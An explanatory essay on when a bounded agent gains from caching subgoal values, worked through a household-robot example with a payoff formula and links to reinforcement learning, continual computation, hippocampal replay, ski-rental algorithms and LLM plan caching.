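# When does it pay a bounded agent to cache the value of a subgoal?

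## What is a cached subgoal value, and why would an agent keep one?

A cached subgoal value is a stored estimate of how much it is worth to reach some intermediate state, which an agent uses without recalculating it. A driver who fills the tank whenever fuel runs low, with no particular trip in mind, acts on such a value. The term "cached" comes from computing, where programmers store the result of a slow calculation to reuse it later. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it for the values that people and animals carry over from past rewards. Storing a value saves thought, but it may no longer fit the situation when the agent uses it.

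### The robot and its battery

A household robot might carry laundry upstairs, take out the rubbish and fetch parcels from the gate. Nearly all of its errands need a charged battery, but hardly any need an umbrella, which is useful only when something has to stay dry while crossing the yard on a wet day. Before each errand, the robot could work out how much a full charge would help, or it could store a number for the value of a full charge and use it every time.

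Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has an earlier version of this example, in which a robot collects cans for recycling. At each step the robot can search for a can, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge, and it chooses based on whether its energy is high or low. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out during a search, the robot has to be rescued. Recharging earns no reward itself, but a well-designed robot still does it because the charge lets it collect more cans later.

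That robot shows the difference between reward and value. Reward is what the agent gets at the moment. The *value* of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from that state onward, so a state that pays nothing now can still have a high value if paying states usually follow it. Cans are the robot's *terminal goal*, something it pursues for its own sake. A full battery is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues for what the battery leads to, and a *subgoal* is any state worth reaching because it helps to reach something else. (Whether a stored instrumental value can turn into a terminal goal is a separate question.)

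Suppose the household robot earns 10 points of reward for each errand it finishes, and that it finishes 95 percent of its errands on a full battery and 60 percent on a low one. When the battery is low, charging before an errand is then worth 3.5 points on average, minus any reward lost to the delay. The robot could store this 3.5 as the value of charging, but a full battery helps much less on a short trip across the kitchen than on a long haul to the gate.

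### Why not work it out every time?

*Fresh planning* means working out a subgoal's value from the current goal and a model of the world. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of research on human and animal choice, describes it as a search through a tree. The present situation is the root, and each available action opens a branch to a new situation, which has branches of its own. The planner adds up the rewards along each path and picks the action that starts the best one. As the tree gets deeper, the search soon requires unrealistic amounts of processing and working memory.

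*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) describes a game in which a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. Each turn offers four operations, one of which is adding 2, and only the final number scores. Four choices over ten turns make 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. The player can avoid trying them all by working backward and recording, for every number at every turn, the best score still reachable from there. For instance, if each number scores its face value, then 97 with one turn left has a value of 99. The table needs only about a thousand entries, and the player gets each one by comparing four entries for the following turn. With the table, the work grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of quadrupling with each added turn. Because only the final number scores, every value in the table except the final scores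 is instrumental.

All of that reuse happens inside a single game with fixed scores. The household robot has to reuse values across errands with different immediate goals. Wentworth's player would have to recompute most of the table if the final number to aim for changed with every game. A stored subgoal value is usable across tasks only when the subgoal's worth stays roughly the same, as the worth of charge does whether the robot is carrying laundry or rubbish.

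An agent that could compute instantly and without using any resources would have no reason to store values. It could plan afresh each time and never do worse, given the same model of the world. Caching therefore makes sense only for a *bounded agent*, one whose computation takes time, uses money or makes it miss opportunities. A robot that plans for ten minutes while a parcel sits in the rain is bounded, and so is a brain. The essay *Cached Thoughts* points out that most neurons fire only 10 to 20 times a second, and 200 at most, so a mental operation can have only about a hundred steps in sequence. An engineer who had to get real-time behaviour from such slow parts would store and look up earlier results wherever possible.

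### Storing a value, a plan or an action

An agent can store a value, a plan or an action to save itself thought. What it can still adjust depends on which of these it stores.

If a laundry basket blocks the corridor to its dock, the robot that has stored the value of charge still rates a full battery as highly as before. It can look for a way round through the kitchen, or weigh the 3.5 points against the urgency of the errand and put off charging. But unless it replans, it will miss a change in the value of charge itself. For example, if the family has moved all of the day's work to a bench with a wall socket, the robot will keep making trips to the dock that gain it nothing.

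A stored plan is a sequence of moves, such as going down the corridor, turning left at the stairs and backing onto the dock. The robot can still check whether the sequence suits today's goal, but once it starts, the moves run as a block, so it can't adjust for the laundry basket. People appear to store both values and plans. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports that participants both relied on stored values and planned over ready-made action sequences in a two-step choice task designed to tell the two apart.

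A stored action is even more rigid. It ties a cue to a response, such as turning left when the battery light turns amber. It includes no estimate of the outcome, so the robot can't weigh turning left against the urgency of an errand, and it turns left even after someone has removed the dock.

Psychologists disagree over whether a habit is a stored value or only a stored action. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes one account, in which a habit is a stored association between an action and its long-run value, so past reward guides the choice rather than present needs. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that this kind of learning depends entirely on how rewarding the outcomes are, whereas a true habit is indifferent to outcomes. An experiment can't settle the question just by showing that a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants,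 because the rat may have stored either an outdated value or only the press.

Researchers call acting on stored values *model-free learning* and planning afresh *model-based learning*. A model-free agent estimates long-run value from the rewards it has received. This uses memory in place of computation, as Dolan and Dayan describe it, but the estimates change only through new experience. A model-based agent learns a model of which actions lead where and searches it whenever it has a decision to make. It can respond at once to news that a route has closed or that an outcome has lost its worth, but the search takes a lot of computation, according to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*.

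The two names fit the distinction between stored and fresh values only loosely, because stored values don't come only from trial and error. The robot can plan once, carefully, and store the result. Something similar may happen in brains. Dolan and Dayan discuss the suggestion that when a resting or sleeping rat's brain replays routes through a maze, its model-based system is training its model-free one. People also adopt values from one another. In Wentworth's example, someone hears that broccoli is healthy and values it more from then on. Hearsay is quick but can introduce errors, since a person can just as easily absorb the idea that spreading some message is very important when doing so serves none of their goals.

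### Cached and amortized values

To *amortize* a computation is to do most of the work up front and reuse the result many times. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022) uses the term to distinguish two kinds of optimizer in machine learning. A *direct* optimizer computes a response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves and replies. An *amortized* optimizer starts from a large collection of situations paired with good solutions and learns a function that predicts a solution from a situation. Collecting the examples and fitting the function takes a lot of work, but afterwards each new answer takes one quick pass through the function, and with enough uses the initial work becomes small per answer.

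According to Millidge, a direct optimizer such as a searching chess program needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem. The amortized one finds the best possible summary of the solutions in its data, which falls short if the data never contained a good one.

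A lookup table also amortizes, because the agent computes a value once and reuses it, but unlike a trained network it stores each value in a separate entry. The robot's table might have one row for charge and another for the umbrella, and an engineer could read, overwrite or delete the row for charge without changing the umbrella's. A neural network stores the results of past computation in numerical weights and uses the same weights to produce every answer, so no single weight holds the value of charge. To change that value, the engineer has to train the network further, which may also shift the value of the umbrella.

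Because a network uses the same weights for every case, it can give an estimate for a case it has never met. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* makes this point about amortized inference in general, and adds that slower computation from scratch should still help when the input is novel or ambiguous, or when accuracy matters most. If a robot must carry a parcel to an attic it has never visited, a table will have no row for the attic, but a network will still give an estimate, good or bad. The shared weights also fit each case a little worse than a solution made for that case alone, a shortfall researchers call the *amortization gap*. *Hybrid predictive coding* traces it to the sharing of parameters across the whole dataset, and *Everything Is Prediction* treats it as the trade-off for answers that take almost no computation once training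 is over. A network can therefore misjudge the value of charge for a particular errand even when nothing in the house has changed since its training.

Both kinds of store allow a partial check for mistakes. In Wentworth's game, each entry should equal the best of the four entries that follow from it, so an agent can find a corrupted entry by comparing it with its neighbours, without recomputing the whole table. The same test works on a network's outputs. But if the scores at the end of the game change and nobody updates the table, the old entries will still pass the test, even though all of them may be wrong.

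Agents that plan usually mix the two methods. Millidge cites AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which uses learned estimates both to suggest promising moves and to evaluate positions where its search stops. Similarly, the household robot can plan its next few steps in detail, as far as the dock, and then use the stored value of a full battery instead of simulating everything it might do with the charge. A cached subgoal value usually replaces the part of the search tree beyond the subgoal in this way. It is less clear how best to divide a fixed budget of computation between search and stored estimates, and a commenter on Millidge's post doubted that anyone had a good model of it yet.

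### What the choice depends on

Whether a value is worth storing depends on three quantities. The first is *recurrence*, how many more times the agent will need the value. The second is the *saving*, the planning effort that each reuse avoids. The third is the expected loss from *stale values*, which are stored values that fresh planning would correct because the world, the goal or the task has changed. This loss depends on how often a value is stale when the agent uses it and how much reward the agent then loses.

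All three factors favour storing the value of a charged battery. The robot needs charge on almost every errand, it would have to simulate the whole errand to work out what that charge is worth, and the answer seldom changes much. The case for storing the umbrella's value is weaker because the robot needs an umbrella only a few times a year and its value changes with the weather. A stored average would be too high on dry days and too low on wet ones. The robot could store one value for rain and another for sunshine, but it would then have to check the sky before using either, which also takes effort.

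A subgoal that recurs often may still not be worth caching. Nearly every carrying errand needs an empty tray, but the robot can work that out with one step of planning, so a stored value for the tray would save almost no planning. A subgoal that recurs daily and takes long to evaluate is also a poor candidate if its value changes faster than the robot can update the stored number. Minutes of planning and botched errands are measured in different units, so the formal models convert both into units of reward before comparing them.

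## How is the payoff of caching written down?

The net payoff of caching is the difference between what an agent would spend by working out a subgoal's value afresh every time, and what it would spend and lose by storing the value once and looking it up:

**net payoff = N × (S − m − qL) − B**

N is the number of times the agent expects to need the value later. S is the planning effort that each reuse avoids, and m is the effort of looking the value up. q is the chance that the value is stale when the agent uses it, and L is the average loss when it is. B is the one-off effort of building the stored value. The formula combines terms from research on software caches, the use of idle computing time and animal memory. Each of those fields leaves out some of the terms, and no published model contains exactly this formula.

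### One term at a time

Suppose the household robot takes about as long to work out how much a full charge would help as it does to run an errand. Each time it does this calculation, it gives up one errand worth 10 points, so S is 10.

Looking up a stored value also takes time, because the robot has to find the right entry and judge that it applies. If that takes a tenth as long as planning, m is 1. In software the lookup can be far faster. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (2025) describes a system that stores plans written by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Handling a request with the reuse mechanism took about 23 milliseconds, compared with an assumed 31.8 seconds for writing a new plan, so m was less than a thousandth of S.

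The expected loss from stale values is the probability that a use is stale, q, times the loss when it is, L. Suppose a wrong value for charge sends the robot out on a low battery, and it then sits in the yard for as long as four errands would take, so L is 40. If one use in fifty is stale, q is 0.02 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points per use. This is an average, since the robot loses 40 points on one use in fifty and nothing on the others.

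The bracket is therefore 10 − 1 − 0.8 = 8.2 points per reuse. The robot gains this N times and loses B once. Let B be 30, because the robot must plan three different errands and average the results to get a value that suits errands in general.

B should include only extra work. If the robot has to plan today's errand anyway and keeps the answer, B is just the work of storing it. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SkillCache that works this way. An AI agent first completes a task in the ordinary way, and the system then converts the record of that run into programs for the next request of the same kind, so only the conversion counts towards B.

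### The break-even number of reuses

Caching breaks even when the gains from reuse equal the build cost. Setting the net payoff to zero and solving for N gives

**break-even N = B / (S − m − qL)**

For the value of charge this is 30 / 8.2, or about 3.7, so the robot comes out ahead at the fourth reuse.

*Compiled AI* (2026) gives a simple example from software. A language model writes a program once, using 9,600 tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers bill a model's work. The program then handles each transaction without calling the model. A direct call would use 552 tokens per transaction, so the program breaks even after about 17 transactions (9,600 / 552). This calculation sets both m and qL to zero.

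Ni and colleagues state the same condition as an inequality. Storing the programs saves tokens overall when N × (tokens per run without them − tokens per run with them) > tokens spent building them. The tokens per run with the programs already include those spent using the store, so the difference corresponds to S − m. In dollars, SkillCache recovered its build cost after 1.1 reuses with one language model and 1.5 with another.

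Counting tokens captures only some of the losses from failed programs. Ni and colleagues also tried building the programs without first observing a completed run. On 32 of 84 tasks, a program failed visibly and the model had to recover. Those runs used 92 percent as many tokens as ordinary work, compared with 71 percent across all the tasks, so most of the saving disappeared. On another 10 tasks, a program returned a wrong answer without any error, and 9 of those runs scored zero. A token count can still show a saving on such a run, so the payoff needs a separate term, such as L, to include the lost score.

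### Three subgoals over 100 errands

The same formula can give very different results for subgoals in one household. Suppose the robot expects 100 errands and is deciding whether to store values for a full charge, an umbrella and a propped-open back door. It needs the value of the open door as often as the value of charge, because most errands can go through the yard. But the family often parks the car across the yard, which makes the open door worthless, so a stored value is wrong on 30 percent of uses. The numbers are invented, and S, m, L and B are the same for all three subgoals.

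| Subgoal | N | q | Gain per use (S − m − qL) | Gain over all uses | Net payoff after B = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 95 | 0.02 | 8.2 | 779 | +749 |
| Umbrella | 3 | 0.02 | 8.2 | 24.6 | −5.4 |
| Open back door | 95 | 0.30 | −3 | −285 | −315 |

Adding up the points directly gives the same answer for charge. Planning afresh 95 times would use 950 points. With a stored value, the robot uses 30 points to build it and 95 on lookups, and expects to lose 76 to stale values. That totals 201 points, which is 749 fewer.

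Caching the umbrella's value loses points because the robot needs the umbrella too rarely. Even if the stored value were never wrong, three uses would bring in 27 points, and building it takes 30. With the original q, a fourth use would turn the loss into a gain of 2.8 points.

Caching the back door's value is not worthwhile either, but for a different reason. Each use of the stored value saves 9 points, net of the lookup, but loses an average of 12 because the value may be out of date. The robot would lose an average of 3 points per use even if computing and storing the value took no points.

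### More uses can mean a larger loss

Storing the value of the open door is by far the worst choice of the three, but multiplying how often a subgoal recurs, how much planning it saves and how likely its value is to be right would rank the door well above the umbrella. With the numbers above, that score would be 95 × 10 × 0.98, or 931, for charge, 665 for the open door and about 29 for the umbrella.

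The loss from using a stale value should be subtracted from the saving, not treated as a discount on it, because the loss can be much larger than the saving and make the result negative. That result is then multiplied by the number of uses. If the robot expects 200 errands instead of 100, and the uses double with them, the payoff for charge rises to 1,528, the umbrella's becomes +19.2, and the door's falls from −315 to −600.

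Caching can therefore be worthwhile only if S is greater than m + qL. For the robot, this means that q must be below 9/40, or 0.225. The break-even point rises slowly at first, then steeply as q approaches this limit. It is 6 uses when q is 0.1, 30 when q is 0.2 and 150 when q is 0.22. Close to the limit, a small error in the estimate of q can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether caching is ever worthwhile.

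All of this assumes that the robot uses the stored value every time, but it could instead decide case by case. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (Atalar, Beyene and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a chatbot's answers and may reuse one when a similar message arrives. For each message, the system compares the estimated cost of a fresh answer with the risk that the stored answer is unacceptable, multiplied by a penalty for unacceptable answers. It then picks the option with the lower figure. The risk corresponds to q and the penalty to L, and the frequency of each kind of message takes the place of N. There is no separate build cost, but the cache can hold only a limited number of answers.

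An agent with this freedom avoids using the cache when doing so would lose points. Suppose the car blocks the yard on 25 of the 95 errands, and the door's stored value is wrong on all of those but on only 5 percent of the other 70. The overall staleness is still 30 percent. Glancing at the yard before each lookup uses 1 point, which raises m from 1 to 2. On each of the 70 clear errands, the robot gains 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 points. On each of the 25 blocked ones, it loses 1 point for the glance, skips the lookup and plans from scratch. The net payoff is 420 − 25 − 30 = +365, compared with −315 for using the stored value on every errand without glancing.

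The glance works because the car reliably indicates a stale value, but often there is no such sign. Atalar and colleagues give the example of a customer who types "Yes, that's right" while booking tickets. The same words need different replies in different conversations, so the similarity of two messages is weak evidence that one answer will do for both. The earlier *Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2025) made the penalty for a mismatch proportional to the distance between two queries. Atalar and colleagues instead train their system to estimate the risk from judgements of whether particular reuses were acceptable.

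A system can also turn its cache off. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes one that stores plans for AI agents and does this when requests repeatedly fail to match a stored plan. Extracting keywords and building cache entries accounted for about 1 percent of the total cost on average, and 1.31 percent when no request found a match. Turning the cache off therefore saves little money, but it also avoids the roughly four seconds it takes to build each new entry.

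### Horvitz: the value of keeping a result

In *Principles and applications of continual computation*, Horvitz (2001) worked out how a computer should use its idle time to prepare for problems it may have to solve later. Part of that work deals with results the computer already has. Its memory is limited, so it needs a measure of the value of keeping each result.

His equation multiplies the probability that a problem will come up by the difference that the stored result would make:

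**value of keeping a result = p × (utility with the result − utility without it)**

With the result in memory, the computer may answer sooner or spend the same time improving its answer, so the difference between the two utilities covers more than saved time. Each utility includes the effect of the further computing that the computer would do in that case.

If a stored result only saves planning, the difference is S − m. The robot needs the value of charge on 95 of 100 errands, so p is 0.95 and keeping the value is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 points per errand, or 855 points over 100 errands. Subtracting the expected staleness loss of 76 points and the 30 points it takes to build the cache gives 749 again.

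Horvitz's equation has no term for a result that has become wrong since the computer stored it. It would therefore give the open back door a value of 855 points, the same as charge. One could lower the utility of having the result to allow for staleness, but would first have to estimate q and L. The equation also omits the build cost, which makes sense for a result that already exists.

Adding up errands in this way requires that the probabilities stay the same and that one errand doesn't affect the next. Horvitz makes this assumption when he extends his policies over several periods. If the robot's umbrella errands all come in one wet week, it also has to consider likely sequences of errands. Horvitz also lets an agent give less weight to distant benefits, which would make N a weighted count.

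A robot that is idle on its dock overnight can work out the umbrella's value while giving up almost nothing else, so it keeps nearly all of the 24.6 points from three uses. But if the night is too short to prepare for every problem, time spent on one is taken from another. Horvitz proves that, to minimize the expected delay on its next problem, a computer should start with the most likely problem, finish it, and move on to the next most likely, however long each takes. A second of preparation saves a second of delay only if that problem comes up, so the expected saving is greatest for the most likely problem.

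Switching from one problem to another may itself lose some value. When each problem yields value at a steady rate, switching is worthwhile only if the average idle time left exceeds the value lost by switching divided by the difference between the two rates. The break-even point for caching has the same form, a fixed loss divided by the gain per unit of use.

### When memory is limited

With unlimited storage, an agent could keep every value with a positive payoff. When storage is limited, Horvitz treats the choice of what to keep as a *knapsack problem*, the task of filling a bag of fixed size with the most valuable set of items. Finding the best set can take an impractical amount of computation when there are many items, so he suggests the shortcut of ranking results by value per unit of memory and storing them in that order.

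Suppose the robot has room for ten numbers. A table for charge, with separate entries for different rooms and loads, would add 749 points but fill all ten places. Two smaller tables, one for a clean gripper and one for an unlocked gate, would add 400 points each and take up five places each. The charge table adds the most points of any single table, but it adds 74.9 points per place, while the smaller tables add 80. Storing both smaller tables gives the robot 800 points, 51 more than storing the charge table.

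The ranking can also lead to a poor choice. If one value earns 20 points and needs one place, while another earns 150 and needs all ten, the first ranks higher and storing it leaves no room for the second, so the robot collects 20 points instead of 150. According to Horvitz, an approximation procedure that uses the ranking can come within a factor of two of the best possible store, and a limited search among different sets can improve the result.

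Unfinished calculations are another difficulty because a rough early estimate may need as much memory as a finished one but be worth much less. A computer with full memory would keep discarding such estimates before it could improve them. Horvitz suggests using the expected value of the finished result as an upper limit on the unfinished one's value when deciding whether to keep it.

### Gain and need: the value of an update

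Neuroscientists have a related equation for the value of updating something already in the store. It comes from research on the replay of routes in a resting rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2019), in *Rational Arbitration of Hippocampal Replay*, set out a model of replay that two of them had published the year before. The simulated animal always acts on stored values and uses its pauses to improve them. Each step of replay recalculates the value of one action in one state, and its worth is

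**value of an update = gain × need**

*Gain* is the extra reward that the agent can expect on each visit to the state because the update changes what it does there. To calculate it, one takes the change in the probability of choosing each action, multiplies it by the action's updated value and adds up the results:

Gain(s) = Σ<sub>a</sub> Q<sub>new</sub>(s, a) × [π<sub>new</sub>(a | s) − π<sub>old</sub>(a | s)]

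Here s is the state, Q<sub>new</sub>(s, a) is the value of action a after the update, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses that action.

For example, the robot stands at the foot of the stairs and always takes the route with the higher stored value. The corridor has a value of 5 and the kitchen a value of 3. If an update raises the kitchen to 9, the robot switches routes and the gain is 9 − 5, or 4. If an update lowers the corridor to 1, the robot also switches, and the gain is 3 − 1, or 2. But if an update raises the corridor from 5 to 8, the robot goes on doing what it did before and the gain is zero, even though the old value was badly wrong. (An agent that sometimes chooses at random would gain slightly, since it would take the corridor more consistently.)

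*Need* is the number of times the agent expects to be in the state, with later visits counting for less. If the weight falls by a tenth with each step, a visit now counts as 1, a visit one step later as 0.9 and a visit two steps later as 0.81. A robot that is at the stairs now and returns every fifth step has a need of about 2.44. Discovering the better kitchen route is worth about 4 × 2.44, or 9.8 points. An update has no value if it changes no choice, or if the agent will never return to the state.

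Multiplying is exact here because the update changes the agent's behaviour in only one state. Any difference in total reward therefore arises on visits to that state, and each visit contributes the same gain, so the total is the gain times the discounted number of visits. The update might also change how often the agent returns to that state. To include every effect exactly once, the derivation counts visits under the old behaviour and measures the gain with action values that assume the new behaviour.

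The product is exact only if the agent can change its choices in one state without changing them in others, as it can with a lookup table. A neural network shares weights across states, so the gains must be summed over every state whose choices change. The agent in the simulations also has only estimates of the action values, so the number it calculates is an estimate.

Need corresponds to N, with later uses discounted. Gain measures how much better the agent does with a corrected value than with the old one, so it resembles qL rather than the whole bracket in the payoff formula. The model has no counterpart to S or m, because the simulated animal never plans at the moment of choice and so has no planning to save. The model also leaves out the time that an update takes. Agrawal and colleagues count this time against the value of replay and let the agent replay only while the net value is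 positive.

Antonov and Dayan (2025) point out in *Exploring replay* that the original model also assumes the agent knows its environment fully. In their example, the agent chooses between two levers. It knows that one pays out 51 percent of the time, and its best guess for the other is 50 percent, with a lot of uncertainty. The original calculation assigns the larger gain to the known lever. Antonov and Dayan's version assigns it to the uncertain lever, because it includes what the agent might learn by trying that lever, which could turn out to be much better.

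The equation also leaves out how one update can enable another, because it values each separately. Suppose the dock has moved and the robot has to update its stored values one at a time, from the far end of the corridor back to the stairs. If the update at the far end changes no choice there, its gain is zero, even though the value at the stairs can't change until the robot has done it. The calculation is also circular, because the agent needs the updated value to know the gain exactly, and it has that value only after doing the update. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own version.

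## How often must a subgoal recur, and how can the agent know?

With the numbers used so far, the household robot must use a stored value at least four times for building it to be worthwhile. It seldom knows in advance whether it will use the value that often. If it knows which errands to expect, it can count the ones that need the subgoal. Otherwise it has to decide as the uses occur, or estimate future need from past use.

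### Adding up the tasks that share a subgoal

Several unlikely tasks can together make a subgoal very likely. Shahaf and Horvitz (2009), in *Investigations of Continual Computation*, extended Horvitz's work on idle time to tasks that have parts in common. They treat each task as a set of subtasks. The probability that the next task needs a given subtask is then the sum of the probabilities of all the tasks that contain it:

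**p(subtask) = Σ p(task), over every task that contains the subtask**

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the robot's next errand is laundry, which requires a route up the stairs. The next errand could also be fetching a parcel (20 percent), taking out the rubbish (20 percent) or watering the garden (15 percent), all of which require a route across the yard. Although laundry is the most likely single errand, the robot is more likely to need the yard route (55 percent) than the stairs route (30 percent).

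If each route takes eight minutes to plan and the robot has ten idle minutes, it should start with the yard. It then saves an expected 8 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.30 = 5 minutes on the next errand. Starting with the stairs would save 8 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.55 = 3.5 minutes. Shahaf and Horvitz's Proposition 3.1 shows that Horvitz's most-likely-first rule also holds for subtasks, as long as the agent can work on them in any order.

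The same sum gives N. If the mix of errands stays the same, the robot will need the yard route about 55 times in 100 errands and the stairs route about 30 times. This works because a route's cached value applies to every errand that uses it. If a subgoal's worth varies between errands, as with a full battery, N should include only the errands in which its worth is about the same, or the agent should count the mismatches as stale uses.

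Shahaf and Horvitz also simulated preparing for several tasks at once. Each task was to refresh a stored copy of a web page, and the simulation was based on how often real pages changed. Most of the time, preparing ahead produced 10 to 30 percent more value than waiting for tasks to arrive. At some moments it produced less, because the computer was working on future tasks while current ones waited.

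### When subtasks have to come in order

Starting with the most likely subtask can fail if some subtasks have to wait for others. Suppose the robot must map two rooms before it can plan the route between them. Mapping a room takes a long time and planning a route takes a moment, and a minute spent planning saves slightly more expected time than a minute spent mapping. Mapping three rooms in a row lets the robot plan two routes, while mapping three rooms that all connect to one another lets it plan three. The value of mapping a room therefore depends on which other rooms the robot maps.

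Shahaf and Horvitz proved that this kind of problem is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively in the worst ones. The points and links of the network in their proof correspond to the rooms and routes here. The agent has just enough time to map k rooms and plan a route for every pair of them, and it can reach a target saving only if it finds k rooms that all connect to one another. Finding such a group is the clique problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. With 40 rooms and time to map 20, there are about 138 billion possible groups. A robot with six rooms and time to map three has only 20, so it could compare them all.

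### Deciding without knowing N

Often the agent has no probabilities to add up, a situation that computer scientists study as the *ski rental problem*. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) describes a version in which a skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, without knowing how many days of skiing are left. Renting corresponds to planning afresh, at S points per use, and buying corresponds to building a stored value for B points. The model assumes at first that the stored value takes no points to use, just as skis need no further rent once the skier owns them.

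The agent should plan afresh at each use until its total planning computation equals B, the computation needed to build the stored value, and then build the value at the next use. This takes at most twice as much computation as the best choice in hindsight. If the subgoal stops recurring before the agent builds anything, the agent has only planned afresh, which was also the best choice. If the subgoal recurs again, the agent has used B on planning and B on building, or 2B in all, while building at the start would have taken B.

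With S at 10 and B at 30, the robot plans from scratch three times and builds at the fourth use. (If B is not a multiple of S, it builds when planning again would take the total past B.) Kumar and colleagues' skier buys one day sooner, on day b, which brings the worst-case cost slightly below twice the best cost. If the robot did the same, it would build at the third use and use 50 points where 30 would have been enough.

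When each plan takes little effort compared with B, no rule with a fixed building point can guarantee using less than twice the effort of the best choice in hindsight. If an agent builds after spending x on planning and the subgoal never recurs, its total effort is x + B. It could have kept planning for a total of about x, or built at the start for B. Unless x equals B, x + B is more than twice the smaller of these, so only building at x = B keeps the factor down to two.

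A real stored value still costs something to use, like the skis in *Ski rental with two general options* (2008), where the skier goes on paying a reduced rent after choosing the "buy" option. For the value of charge, the lookup and the expected staleness loss come to 1.8 points per use instead of 10, a fraction of 0.18. If β stands for this fraction, the agent should build once fresh planning, including the plan it is about to make, adds up to

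**B / (1 − β)**

For the robot this is 30 / 0.82, or 36.6 points, which it reaches at the fourth use. This is the earlier break-even point, measured in points instead of uses. An agent that builds at exactly 36.6 points has spent 36.6 on planning and 30 on building, when 36.6 would have been enough. The worst-case factor is therefore 2 − β, or 1.82.

Waiting adds little to the total if the subgoal turns out to recur often. When the robot needs the value of charge 95 times, it uses 225.6 points with this rule, 12 percent more than the 201 it would have used by building at once. It needs the umbrella only three times, so it never builds and avoids the loss that caching would have caused. But the rule doesn't guarantee a gain over planning afresh. If the robot had stopped needing charge after the fourth use, it would have used 61.8 points, compared with 40 for four fresh plans.

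### Choosing the moment at random

An agent can lower the worst-case factor by choosing at random when to build. In *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, Karlin, Manasse and colleagues (1990) proved that this can keep average computation within e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the least possible in hindsight, and that no random rule can guarantee a lower factor. They were studying computers in which several processors hold copies of the same data. When one processor changes its copy, it can use a little communication to update the others each time, or delete the other copies and risk needing much more communication if another processor soon needs the data.

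In the simplest version, the agent picks an amount of planning x between 0 and B and builds after spending it. The probability density for x is

f(x) = e<sup>x/B</sup> / [B(e − 1)]

This makes late building more likely than early building. The agent has a 38 percent chance of building before it has spent half of B. Suppose that planning afresh for every use would cost z in total, where z is no more than B. The agent's expected cost is then

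∫<sub>0</sub><sup>z</sup> (x + B) f(x) dx + z ∫<sub>z</sub><sup>B</sup> f(x) dx = z × e/(e − 1)

The first integral covers the cases in which the agent builds before the uses run out, and the other term covers the rest. The factor is the same for every z, so no stopping point is especially bad for the agent. If planning would take more effort than B, the expected effort stays at B × e/(e − 1), while the best choice takes B.

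This holds on average, but a single run can go worse. For example, an agent may happen to build the cache almost immediately and never need the value again. It also holds only if the number of uses doesn't depend on the agent's random choice. If someone could watch the agent and end the uses as soon as it built the cache, randomness would not help.

Karlin and colleagues also considered an agent that learns from earlier runs of uses. The umbrella's value, for example, may come up many times in one wet spell and then not at all until the next. If the lengths of these spells follow a fixed distribution, the agent can record them and work out the best fixed point at which to build. Its average effort then approaches at most 1.58 times the best in hindsight, because the random rule is a mixture of fixed building points and the best of those points can't do worse on average than the mixture. An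 agent that remembers only the last spell, and builds early if that spell was long, stays within three times the best in hindsight even if the spells follow no pattern.

### When the stored value expires

Skis last as long as the skier needs them in this model, but stored values can go out of date. The BahnCard, a German railway pass, is a closer match because its discount lasts for a limited period. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule in which a traveller adds up the prices of the full-price tickets bought within the last such period, including the one now due, and buys a card when the total reaches the card's price divided by 1 − β. Here β is now the fraction of the full fare that the traveller pays with the card. The total cost is still at most 2 − β times the best in hindsight, although the best plan may now include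 several cards.

The guarantee therefore still holds when a stored value has a known expiry date. If the value lasts a month, the robot can apply the same rule but count only the last month's planning. With three umbrella errands a year, it would then never build the value. If it counted planning over its lifetime instead, it would eventually build a value that would probably expire before the next wet day.

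The guarantee fails if the value goes stale and the agent doesn't notice. Suppose the robot plans three times, builds the value of charge, and the value immediately becomes wrong. Each later use loses 1 point to the lookup and 40 to the mistake, whereas planning afresh would lose 10. After ten uses, the robot has lost 60 + 410 = 470 points. Thirteen fresh plans would have lost 130, so it has lost 3.6 times as many points as necessary. With more uses the factor approaches 4.1, and with a larger loss per mistake it could reach any size. The agent needs a way to detect stale values, or a limit on how long it trusts them, for the ski rental guarantee to hold.

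### Using a forecast

A forecast of N can help the agent build sooner, but following it blindly is risky. If the robot expects two uses and gets 500, it will plan afresh every time and use 5,000 points, when building a value would have taken 30 points and using it none. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the forecast change when the agent builds, but only within limits. They set the limits with a number λ between 0 and 1, which is lower the more the agent trusts the forecast. The agent builds once it has spent about λB on planning if the forecast is high, or about B/λ if it is low.

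With λ at one half, the agent uses at most 1.5 times the minimum possible computation when the forecast is right and at most 3 times when it is wrong. A randomized version of the rule lowers these factors to about 1.27 and 2.54 when B is large compared with the computation needed for one plan. According to *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020), this is essentially the best trade-off any randomized rule can achieve.

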